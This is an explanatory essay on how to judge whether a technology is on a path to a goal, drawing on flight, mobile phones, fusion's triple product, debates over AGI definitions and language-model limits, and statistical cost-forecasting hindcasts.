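# How to judge whether a technology is on a path to a stated goal, and why experts often decline to say

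## What it means to be on a path to a goal

Engineers, investors and governments often have to judge whether a technology will one day do what people hope it will. Nobody yet sells electricity from a fusion reactor, and nobody has built a quantum computer that pays for itself through useful work. Several AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most cognitive work, but they disagree with their critics, and sometimes with one another, about how near it is. In each field, some people say the work is on course and others say it is heading for a dead end.

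The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces modern technology forecasting to a 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces, which surveyed wartime inventions and their implications for future research. Since then, forecasters have mostly tried to predict when a technology will arrive, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. Whether the current approach can reach the goal at all is a narrower question that comes before these.

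### Four claims

Someone who says that a technology is "on track" may mean any of four things:

1. The goal is possible in principle. No law of nature forbids it.
2. There is progress. The technology does better than it used to on some measure that bears on the goal.
3. The present approach, continued and improved in foreseeable ways, will reach the goal. This is the path claim.
4. The goal will arrive by a stated date.

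The history of flight shows the difference between saying that a goal is possible, that people are making progress, that an approach is on a path to the goal, and that the goal will be reached by a certain date. Birds had always shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but for most of history people who tried to copy them made no progress. By the late nineteenth century the inventor Hiram Maxim had, by his own account, everything working except the engine. As the technology analyst Benedict Evans recounts in *Not even wrong*, Maxim could not make a steam engine with enough power for its weight, a problem the internal combustion engine later solved. Maxim had made real progress, but steam power was not on a path to flight. The Wright brothers flew with a petrol engine in 1903, and from then on their approach was on a path to crossing the English Channel. A prediction that someone would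 make the crossing by 1905 would still have been wrong, because Louis Blériot made it in 1909.

A forecast of a date can also come true when the claim about the path is false. Piston engines carried aviation forward for decades, but nobody could have built a Boeing 707 with them. Someone who expected ever larger piston engines to bring cheap mass air travel by the 1970s would have been right about the date but wrong about the path.

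Tom's Guide, in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In April 2026 he had named several problems that researchers must solve first, including learning continually from experience, keeping track of information over long tasks, and reasoning without elementary mistakes. His forecast is consistent with these problems being unsolved. But whether he is making a path claim depends on whether the solutions will come from improving present systems or from new inventions, and we can't tell that from the date.

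### What a path claim needs

A claim that a technology is on a path to a goal needs four things before others can check it: a description of the goal clear enough that people would recognise it if it were reached, a measure that rises as the goal gets nearer, a list of the remaining obstacles with a known way past each, and enough money, time and materials for the work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, asks for much of this in its audit of quantum-computing companies. Each company must describe a machine, then draw up a plan that covers the risks, the steps to reduce them and the prototypes required.

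In a longer 2017 essay, also called *Not even wrong*, Evans compares the Wright Flyer with the rocket pack, mainly by the obstacles to improving each. Both machines carried one person a few hundred metres, and both looked like expensive toys. The Flyer had a roadmap. Builders could replace wood and fabric with aluminium and fit more and bigger engines, and Evans sees no barrier in principle between the machine of 1903 and the airliners and bombers of the 1940s. The Bell Rocket Belt of the early 1960s had no such roadmap. It flew for only 21 seconds because it burned almost a litre of fuel a second. By Evans's figures, half an hour in the air would take nearly two tonnes of fuel, far more than a person can carry, and extra fuel adds weight that takes still more fuel to lift. Sixty years of work have raised the flying time to about 30 seconds, which is progress but not a path to any particular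 goal. Philosophers use the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating any early success as the start of a path to the goal.

A theory of why a technology will get better, or why it won't, helps predict whether it will succeed. Evans uses the Flyer and the rocket pack to show that two familiar remarks have no predictive value. "It doesn't work today" and "everything didn't work once" were true of both the Flyer, which succeeded, and the rocket pack, which didn't, so neither remark helps tell them apart.

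Evans insists that these judgments don't depend on hindsight. He is clearly right about the rocket pack, since anyone could have done the fuel arithmetic in 1962. The claim that the Flyer's future was "entirely clear" in 1903 is harder to check. Evans says that people plotted the next couple of decades at the time, but he doesn't name them.

His other cases show that a roadmap is more than a yes-or-no matter:

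- A technology may have no roadmap at one date and acquire one later. The car phones of the late 1940s filled the boot of a car, and a city's radio spectrum had room for only dozens of calls at once. Nobody could start work in 1948 on shrinking the device to pocket size, because that needed the computer revolution, or on carrying millions of calls, because that needed the idea of dividing a city into cells. By the late 1970s engineers had both.
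- The roadmap may run through somebody else's industry. Early handheld computers and the virtual-reality headsets of the 1980s and 1990s needed cheaper, faster chips, which were on their way. The sensible plan, in Evans's words, was to "forget about this for 20 years".
- It may stop short of the destination. Evans suspected that self-driving cars had reached this point, with the last tenth of the problem holding most of the effort and perhaps calling for a different method. (Driverless taxis have since begun to carry paying passengers in several cities, so that suspicion needs at least some trimming.)

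The test's weakness is that it reflects only what people know at the time. In his 2017 essay, Evans also applied it to voice interfaces and saw no roadmap to a system that could answer any question. He thought this would take general AI, which he placed at least a few decades away. About six years later, people were asking chatbots spoken questions on almost any subject and getting answers, though not always correct ones. A judgment that there is no known path can hold for sixty years when it rests on a physical limit, as with the rocket pack, but it may not last ten when it rests only on nobody having thought of a way yet.

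Goals that involve use as well as performance also depend on demand. Putting a phone in every pocket requires a phone that fits and a public that wants it, and Evans concedes that no engineering roadmap can establish that the public will want it.

### Curves, rates and track records

Much of the argument over path claims concerns the shape of a line on a chart. Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period, so that the time it takes to double stays fixed. A logistic curve, also called an S-curve or sigmoid, begins in almost the same way, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest version its rate of growth at any moment is

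rate = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*L*),

where *x* is the present level, *L* the ceiling and *r* the growth rate at the very start. While *x* is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As *x* nears *L* the bracket shrinks towards zero, and growth stops.

Suppose that two quantities both start at 1 and at first double about once a year, and that the second has a ceiling of 100:

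| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

The logistic curve rises most between years 6 and 7, when it passes 50, half its ceiling. This is the inflection point, after which its growth slows. In year 3 the two quantities are 8 and 7, a difference that a small measurement error would hide. By year 10 one is eleven times the other.

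A plateau is a period in which a measure of performance stops rising, or nearly does. It may mean that the technology has reached a limit, as piston engines did. It may also mean only that the measure has reached its maximum, since a test score cannot go above 100 per cent however good the system is. A plateau in one approach need not delay the goal if another approach takes over, as the jet engine did from the piston engine. The National Research Council cautions that any trend will continue only if the forces that produced it persist.

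Three more terms help in judging how far to trust a forecast. A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases. If 12 of 100 similar projects reached their goal within ten years, the base rate is 12 per cent, and someone who gives the next project an 80 per cent chance should explain what makes it different. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them occur. A hindcast tests a forecasting method on the past. The tester gives the method only the data up to, say, 2010, and compares its forecasts for 2020 with the real figures.

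Hype means claims about a technology's prospects that go beyond the evidence, whether or not the technology later succeeds. A salesman who in 1947 promised everyone a pocket telephone would have been hyping it, even though nearly everyone now has one.

### When nobody has fixed the goal

Describing the goal has caused more trouble in AI than any other part of a path claim, though it looks like the easiest part. In quantum computing, by contrast, DARPA wants to know whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose computational value exceeds its cost. People can dispute the value, since someone has to estimate it, but value and cost are both sums of money, so two people who disagree can go through the figures line by line.

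Two of the best-known definitions of AGI differ on whether it depends on what a system gets done or how it learns, so a machine could meet one and fail the other. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that had mastered every existing occupation from enormous quantities of data, but was slow to learn anything new, could meet OpenAI's definition and fail ARC Prize's. A machine that learned exactly as well as an ordinary person would meet ARC Prize's definition, but it might fail OpenAI's because it might outperform hardly anybody.

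Each definition calls for different evidence. Applying OpenAI's definition means looking at jobs. Todd did this in *Do we already have AGI?* in spring 2026, when he asked whether an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job and found that this was clearly not yet true. Applying ARC Prize's definition means looking at how much experience a system needs before it can do something new.

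In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, whose results were stronger on puzzle games than on tests closer to office work. ARC Prize tested Astra on its puzzle games in two set-ups, and in the more favourable one Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step work.

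OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra had just nearly completed ARC Prize's own test, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out much of what the real world demands. The AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that Brockman had named no definition, test or threshold. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not accept that Astra is AGI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. Her objection is that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge Astra by, rather than that Astra falls short of one.

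The same difficulty arises in contracts. For years an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so someone had to be able to determine when that happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, traces the changes in wording. OpenAI's charter supplied the broad definition. Press reports in December 2024 described a private test under which AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies assigned verification to a panel of independent experts. In April 2026 they made the payments between them independent of technical progress, which Willison considers the end of the clause. The profit test would have been easy to apply, but a company could pass it with products that nobody would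 call generally intelligent.

Definitions of a goal can also change over time. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, notes that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Removing the hardest part of a goal brings it nearer even if no machine has improved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI timelines to differing definitions, though it acknowledges that real disputes about the facts remain.

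People who argue about whether a technology is on a path to a goal use several kinds of evidence. Some make theoretical arguments about what an approach lacks or what is physically impossible. Others extend trends, in AI or across many technologies, or point to benchmarks, field experiments and systems already in use. The evidence also includes companies' promises, investors' backing, occasional independent audits, expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and how earlier public forecasts turned out. Many of the people who know most about a technology decline to give any verdict on it, and listeners tend to treat that as evidence too.

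## Arguments from theory: missing ingredients, physical limits and alternative routes

People often argue about a technology's prospects from first principles, before they look at any data. A critic may say that an approach lacks something essential, or that a physical limit blocks it. A supporter may answer that there are many ways to reach the goal and only one has to work.

### The first-step fallacy

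In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that optimism about AI rested on what he called the first-step fallacy. Researchers had written programs that did a little of what intelligent people do, and they expected the rest to follow. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research for more than forty years, argued that calling something a first step assumes there is a last step that reaches the goal, whereas a man climbing a hill keeps getting higher but will never reach the sky.

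The reasoning that Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus objected to goes like this:

1. The project has produced results that resemble the goal in some way.
2. More work of the same kind will produce results that resemble it more closely.
3. So the project will reach the goal.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, since the climber does get nearer the sky until reaching the top of the hill. The argument needs a further premise, that no remaining step toward the goal requires a different method, and this is usually the point in dispute.

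So early progress doesn't guarantee that a project will reach its goal, but it doesn't mean the project will fail either, because successful projects have early successes too. Dreyfus went further, arguing that there was no reason to think AI was making progress towards its goal, or even that the goal was possible. That claim needs evidence beyond the example of the hill.

Early success is also some evidence that a project can reach its goal. In an invented example, 10 of 100 projects can reach their goals. Nine of those 10 start well, and so do 36 of the other 90. Someone who knows only that a project has started well should put the chance that it can reach its goal at 9 in 45, or 20 per cent, up from 10 per cent. The strength of this evidence depends on how often projects that can't reach their goals also start well. In a field where nearly all of them do, early success is very weak evidence.

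Some researchers never argued from early success. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, John McCarthy (1986) recalled that the research programme he proposed in 1958 had looked difficult to carry out, so he had always expected AI to be a hard scientific problem. The charge of committing the first-step fallacy does not apply to that reasoning.

### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Dreyfus also argued, in a 1965 paper and a 1967 article, that people handle information in ways that no digital computer can. He said that people keep countless facts at the edge of their attention, tolerate ambiguity, and distinguish the essential features of a situation from the accidental ones.

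The AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing Dreyfus of the "unthinkable fallacy" of declaring a procedure impossible because one can't imagine how to carry it out. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that a computer could never use context to work out what words mean, because the context itself depends on the words. Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but the equations can still be solved, giving x = 100 and y = 1.

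He found the same habit in Dreyfus's remarks on memory. Dreyfus thought that computers would take too long to search enormous lists, but he had pictured a machine that reads every item in turn. An ordered list, such as a telephone directory, can be searched without reading every item.

Dreyfus's evidence that the field had stagnated was no better, in Papert's view. Dreyfus had noted that a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that the researchers had deliberately chosen a slow electronic eye because it made programs easier to write and change, and that the time had fallen by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press. (A chess program had also beaten Dreyfus in the meantime.)

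The most useful part of the memo is a list of four kinds of barrier:

- Turing barriers are absolute. No finite machine can do the thing at all.
- Theory barriers come from our own ignorance. Nobody yet knows how to do it.
- Economic barriers are a matter of money, such as the cost of a hundred years of programmers' time or a very large memory.
- People barriers arise when too few people have the talent and knowledge for the work.

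Papert thought Dreyfus had looked at small, cheap experiments and inferred a Turing barrier, when the real obstacles were mostly a lack of money and people. He complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. The later history of neural networks showed that this was a good question.

Papert said he was attacking Dreyfus's arguments and didn't care about his conclusions. Even if Papert's memo refutes the arguments, the conclusions may still be true. A later review, *AI prediction case study 2*, finds that there were many reasons to reject Dreyfus's predictions in 1965, but that rejecting them would still have been a mistake. According to the review, computer scientists should at least have accepted that some of his analysis might be right, and watched whether their field kept repeating the same pattern of success, excitement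 and then difficulties.

Dreyfus might have had a stronger case if he had limited his claim to one kind of AI. An essay he wrote with his brother Stuart (Dreyfus and Dreyfus) describes two schools in early AI: a symbolic school, which used logic and treated the mind as a system that manipulates symbols, and a school that used statistics and took the brain as its model. Most of the programs Dreyfus attacked in the 1960s belonged to the symbolic school, while today's language models descend from the statistical one. But he had said that digital computers of any kind would fail, and that includes the ones that run neural networks.

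### Required steps and alternative routes

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Technology Forecasting*, argues that pessimists routinely break a technology into a chain of steps, find one that looks too hard, and wrongly conclude that the technology will never happen. Engineers can often work around a step, replace it or do without it. For example, a critic could have proved that balloons and propellers would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but the goal was for people to fly, and the proof would not have ruled that out.

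A project's chance of success depends heavily on whether it must complete a chain of required steps or can succeed by any one of several routes. If five steps are all required and each has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 17 per cent. If there are five separate routes and each has only a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that they all fail is also 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 83 per cent.

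Real projects tend to fall somewhere between:

| Structure of the project | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Five required steps, 70% each | 17% |
| Five required steps, with two ways to do each, 70% per way | 62% |
| Five alternative routes, 30% each, independent | 83% |
| Five alternative routes, 30% each, all needing one part that has a 50% chance | 49% |
| Five alternative routes, 30% each, that succeed or fail together | 30% |

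The 49 per cent figure comes from assuming that each route has a 60 per cent chance once the shared part exists. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but if nobody can make the part, all five fail. Routes to the same goal usually depend on something in common, such as a material, a scientific idea or a few investors who may all withdraw in the same year. Required steps are seldom independent either, but their dependence raises the chance of completing them all. A team that has solved four hard problems is probably good at solving them, so it is more likely to solve the fifth.

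Gwern accepts that a chain argument is sometimes right. No route will reach a goal that would break a law of physics, and a project may also have one step that nobody can avoid. His example of the second case is breeding human embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. That step probably has only one workable procedure. He expected the rival method, building a whole genome from chemicals, to arrive first because there are several ways to do it.

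Even a proof may cover less than it seems to. Papert's memo mentions theorems he and Marvin Minsky had worked out about what simple programs can and can't recognise in a figure by combining local measurements. The theorems were correct, but they applied to networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, and today's networks have many.

Gwern's examples are less persuasive than his logic. He cites the Manhattan Project, the Moon landings and Edison's light bulb, all of which succeeded. The first two had almost unlimited money, so their managers could pay for several routes at once. There were also alternative routes to a rocket pack, but sixty years later people still don't commute by one.

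Gwern's argument is also limited because it concerns whether people will reach a goal by some route, whereas a path claim concerns the present approach. When jet engines replaced piston engines, Gwern's kind of optimist was right, but the path claim for piston engines was false. Someone can therefore accept everything Bar-Hillel said about first steps and still expect people to reach the goal.

### Fusion: an equation for the distance

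Fusion researchers can calculate much of the distance left to their goal. In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out the conditions a useful fusion reactor would have to meet. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) rederives his result and compares it with decades of experiments.

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. In a machine that holds its fuel with magnets, the neutron escapes but the helium nucleus stays and heats the fuel. Meanwhile the fuel loses heat by radiation and by conduction. To hold its temperature steady it needs

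outside heating + heating by helium = radiation + conduction.

Heating by helium and loss by radiation both grow with the square of the density, so which is larger depends on the temperature and not on how tightly the fuel is packed. Below about 50 million degrees, radiation removes more heat than the helium supplies, and the fuel can't keep itself hot however well it is insulated.

Conduction depends on the energy confinement time, roughly how long the fuel would take to lose its heat. Putting all this together gives

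*n* × *T* × *τ* = 3*T*² ÷ [(0.2 + 1/*Q*) × *F* − *R*],

where *n* is the density of the fuel, *T* its temperature and *τ* the confinement time. *Q* is the gain, the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy that the fuel absorbs. *F* stands for how fast the fuel releases fusion energy and *R* for how fast it radiates, and both depend only on temperature. The 0.2 is the helium's share.

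Physicists call the left-hand side the triple product. At about 160 million degrees, the most favourable temperature, it has to reach 4.6 × 10²⁰ kiloelectronvolt-seconds per cubic metre for the fuel to release as much energy as it absorbs (*Q* = 1). For ignition, when the fuel needs no outside heating, it has to reach 2.9 × 10²¹, about six times as much. These figures assume pure fuel at an even temperature, and a real machine needs a higher value.

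Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, bring the record up to date. For tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped magnetic machines that have had the most work, it includes these results:

| Year | Machine | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2021 | JET | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
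| 2023 | JET | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2039 (planned) | ITER | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

From 1969 to 1995 the record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling roughly every 20 months. Then it stopped rising, and TFTR, an American machine, still holds the record for tokamaks.

The dates alone don't show whether tokamaks have reached their limit. The operators of the European machine JET weren't trying for a record in 2021 or 2023. They wanted long pulses and practice for ITER, the much larger international machine under construction in France. ITER and SPARC, a private tokamak that its builders planned to run in 2027, are meant to go well past the old record, but both have fallen behind schedule. The pause does show that a trend can stop for thirty years while people wait for the next machine.

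The triple product is a proxy measure, and it can mislead even in a field with such good theory. TFTR's record is above the idealised figure for *Q* = 1, yet the fusion power in that experiment was only about a sixth of the heating power. JET reached 63 per cent in 1997 without setting a triple-product record. The reason is that TFTR's fuel was extremely hot, and extra temperature can't make up for a lack of density or confinement time. Wurzel and Hsu advise readers to check the temperature behind any claim about the triple product.

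The next big advance came from lasers. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires them into a small metal container, which fills with X-rays that crush a pellet of fuel. In December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.0 megajoules and the fuel released 3.1, a gain of about 1.5. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than it took to heat the fuel. By April 2025 NIF had reached 8.6 megajoules from 2.1, a gain of 4.13, although the laboratory announced that figure itself and it hadn't yet been peer reviewed. The triple product stopped being a useful measure for these experiments, because fuel that ignites blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time. A NIF experiment in 2017 had a slightly higher triple product than one in August 2021, but its gain was only 0.03, compared with 0.69 for the later one.

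The gain of 1.5 leaves out the electricity that runs the lasers, which at NIF came to about 300 megajoules. A power station would need better ones. Wurzel and Hsu assume lasers that turn 10 per cent of their electricity into light, and a steam plant that turns 40 per cent of the heat back into electricity. By their formula, a plant then gets back

0.4 × 0.1 × (*Q* + 1)

units of electricity for each unit it uses. With NIF's gain of 1.5 that is 0.1, so nine-tenths of the electricity is lost. With a gain of 4.13 it is about 0.2. The plant breaks even at a gain of 24, and at 100, which Wurzel and Hsu consider the practical minimum for lasers, it gets back four units for every one. Magnetic machines heat their fuel more efficiently and need a gain of only about 20. Wurzel and Hsu would save the name "Kitty Hawk moment" for the day when a machine releases as much fusion energy as it draws in electricity,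 and nobody has got there yet.

The equation also puts rival designs on one scale. Private companies are trying cheaper machines, which *Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain* (2021) describes as already ahead of the early tokamaks. By the triple product, Zap Energy's machine in 2022 was about where tokamaks were in 1974, and TAE Technologies' machine in 2021 was about where they were in 1972. These look like the alternative routes Gwern has in mind, but they are not independent, because they all have to meet Lawson's conditions. Any that burn deuterium and tritium also need a supply of tritium and walls that can withstand the neutrons.

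Lawson's equation covers only the physics of energy gain. Wurzel and Hsu give equal weight to cost, reliability, materials and public acceptance, which have no such formula. They warn that the designs with the best results so far may not be the first to sell electricity.

### What language models may lack

AI researchers have nothing like Lawson's equation. Nobody can name a quantity that a language model would have to reach to become AGI. (A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and is then trained further to be useful.) Critics have to argue from how the models work and from the mistakes they make.

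Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believes that language models are the wrong approach to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that is trying a different one. He thinks text contains only a small part of what a child or an animal learns by looking at things and handling them. He also argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal way to predict the effects of its actions, so that it can plan.

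LeCun has also made a mathematical argument that a language model's longer answers are less likely to be right. The model writes its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has some chance *e* of making the answer wrong, and the error can't be corrected later, an answer of *n* pieces has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of being right. With an error rate of one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 5,000 pieces has a less than 1 per cent chance.

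This is an argument from required steps, and it has the usual weakness, in this case the assumption that the model can't recover from an error. Newer models often check their work, run programs to test it and go back when something looks wrong. If a model catches nine errors out of ten, the 37 per cent rises to 90. The formula is correct, but the result depends on the rate of uncaught errors, and theory doesn't give that rate.

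The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples but can't be relied on to learn a rule and apply it to every case, as a pocket calculator does with addition. On this view, invented facts and silly mistakes result from the design, and more training will make them rarer but won't eliminate them. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with older methods that manipulate symbols.

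The best reply to LeCun and Marcus is that earlier critics made similar arguments and were wrong. Dreyfus thought no digital computer could use context to settle what words mean, but language models now do this in every conversation. Evans's doubts about voice interfaces lasted only about six years. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC Prize's puzzle games is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems can only repeat variations on their training. After the chess defeat, Papert asked Dreyfus how he could know when to trust a method of finding limits that had already misled him.

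That is a fair reason to lower one's confidence in the next claim of this sort, but not to expect every remaining barrier to fall. Expecting the remaining obstacles to give way because the last ten did is the first-step fallacy again, applied to obstacles instead of steps. Astra's weaker results on office work also mean that Marcus's complaint about reliability may still hold. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who likes to say that longer ladders won't get us to the Moon, accepts that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) was a real breakthrough and compares it to the engine that made powered flight possible. But he is still uneasy about predictions of human-level AI within two, three or even seven decades.

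People who expect AGI soon may agree with the sceptics that something is missing, as Hassabis does in his list of unsolved problems. The two groups disagree about whether ordinary improvement will supply the missing parts.

That depends partly on what counts as the same approach. Marcus argued in 2025 that language models that write and run computer code had proved him right, since running code is a way of manipulating symbols. Their developers could call this ability a normal improvement to a language model. Both descriptions fit, so even if a system of this kind reached AGI, the two sides could still disagree about who had been right.

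The two sides could do better by agreeing on a test beforehand. Learning from experience, which is on Hassabis's list, would be a good ability to test. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed once its training ends, so it carries lessons from one day's work to the next only if someone gives it notes or trains it again. A critic who thinks this gap is fatal could name a job that people get steadily better at over several months, and predict that a model with notes will stop improving after a few weeks. The two sides would also have to agree in advance which additions to the model would make it a different approach.

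## Trends across many technologies: how well extrapolation has worked

When theory can't settle how far a technology will go, forecasters usually extrapolate from its record. These records differ a great deal, even among technologies that do the same job. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of electricity. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Nuclear power in the United States became two or three times as expensive in the decades after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. Solar modules cost about $1,910 a watt in 1956 and 82 cents a watt in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

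An investor who noticed the difference in 1980 would still have had to judge whether it would last. Farmer and Lafond tried to answer that question for many technologies by gathering cost records for 66 products, including transistors, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals, beer and milk. They set aside 13 that showed no clear improvement. They then ran hindcasts on the other 53, forecasting later costs from every past year with enough earlier data.

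### From a trend to a probability

Farmer and Lafond work with the logarithm of cost, in which a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. Their model is

log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + shock.

Here *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative when the cost is falling, and the shock is the effect of that year's particular events, such as shortages, inventions and price wars. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The typical size of the shocks, *K*, measures how irregular the record is. If *K* is 0.15, the cost in most years is within about 15 per cent of its trend value.

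Someone who draws a straight line through the data expects the cost to return to that line after a bad year. In a random walk, a bad year instead raises the starting point for every later year, so shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

To look *t* years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the past *m* years and apply it *t* times, starting from today's cost. The typical error in the logarithm is then about

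*K* × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

The *t* term accounts for the new shock each year adds, and the *t*²/*m* term accounts for error in the estimated slope. The forecaster has only *m* years of data to estimate the slope from, and the effect of any mistake in it grows with each year of the forecast. For a forecast 20 years ahead from five years of data, the two terms are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from the slope.

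Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by 10 per cent a year for 20 years, with *K* = 0.15, and that people will start using it for a new purpose once it costs a fifth of what it does today. After ten more years at the same rate, it would cost 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of today's cost. The typical error is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/20), which is 0.58. Dividing and multiplying 35 per cent by *e*^0.58, about 1.8, gives a range from 20 to 62 per cent, which has about a two-in-three chance of containing the actual cost. The chance that the cost will be a fifth of today's or lower is about 17 per cent.

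In the hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, probably because shocks come in runs, with one slow year tending to follow another. Farmer and Lafond correct for this with a number, *θ*, which is zero if the shocks are independent. A value of 0.63 makes the predicted errors match the real ones at nearly every forecast length. But they chose that value because it matched, and averaging the estimates from the separate records gives only 0.25, so the model is at best a good approximation.

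With the correction, the range in the example widens to between 16 and 76 per cent of today's cost. The chance of reaching a fifth changes as follows:

| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a share of today's cost | Chance of a fifth or less, independent shocks | Chance of a fifth or less, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10 | 35% | 17% | 24% |
| 15 | 21% | 48% | 49% |
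| 20 | 12% | 70% | 65% |

Extra uncertainty raises the chance of reaching the goal within ten years, which would require faster progress than the trend predicts, but lowers the chance of reaching it within 20, by which time the trend alone would be enough. Someone who accepts these figures can believe that the technology will probably reach the goal and still refuse to bet that it will do so within ten years.

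Farmer and Lafond based their forecast for solar modules on 33 yearly price changes. They estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast for 2023 works out at about 30 cents a watt, or roughly 34 cents in 2020 prices. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, give a typical price of about 26 cents for 2023. The forecast was a little too high, but the actual price was well within the forecast range.

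Solar is only one success, and Farmer co-wrote both papers, so the 53 hindcasts are better evidence. In them, the technologies that improved fastest also improved least steadily. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year, but its *K* was 0.83, more than five times that of solar modules. A forecast from a steep trend therefore needs a much wider range than one from a gentle trend.

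### Time or production

Forecasters disagree about whether the fall in a technology's cost depends on how much of it is produced or on how much time passes. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aeroplanes became cheaper to make as manufacturers built more of them. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors on a chip, but in its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of production.

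*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws with hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, though Farmer and Lafond later described its contest with Moore's law as roughly a tie. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with a better statistical model. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even though it had the large advantage of using the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has.

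The two laws predict almost the same costs for solar modules because total production grew steadily, doubling about every 2.2 years. Cost fell by 23 per cent with each doubling, which works out to about 11 per cent a year. The laws can differ only when growth in production speeds up or slows down, and total production to date shows such changes only faintly, because adding up many years of output evens out the good and bad years.

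Solar power will soon provide a better test. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 at present growth rates, so growth has to slow before then. Their median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is $8 a megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible growth.

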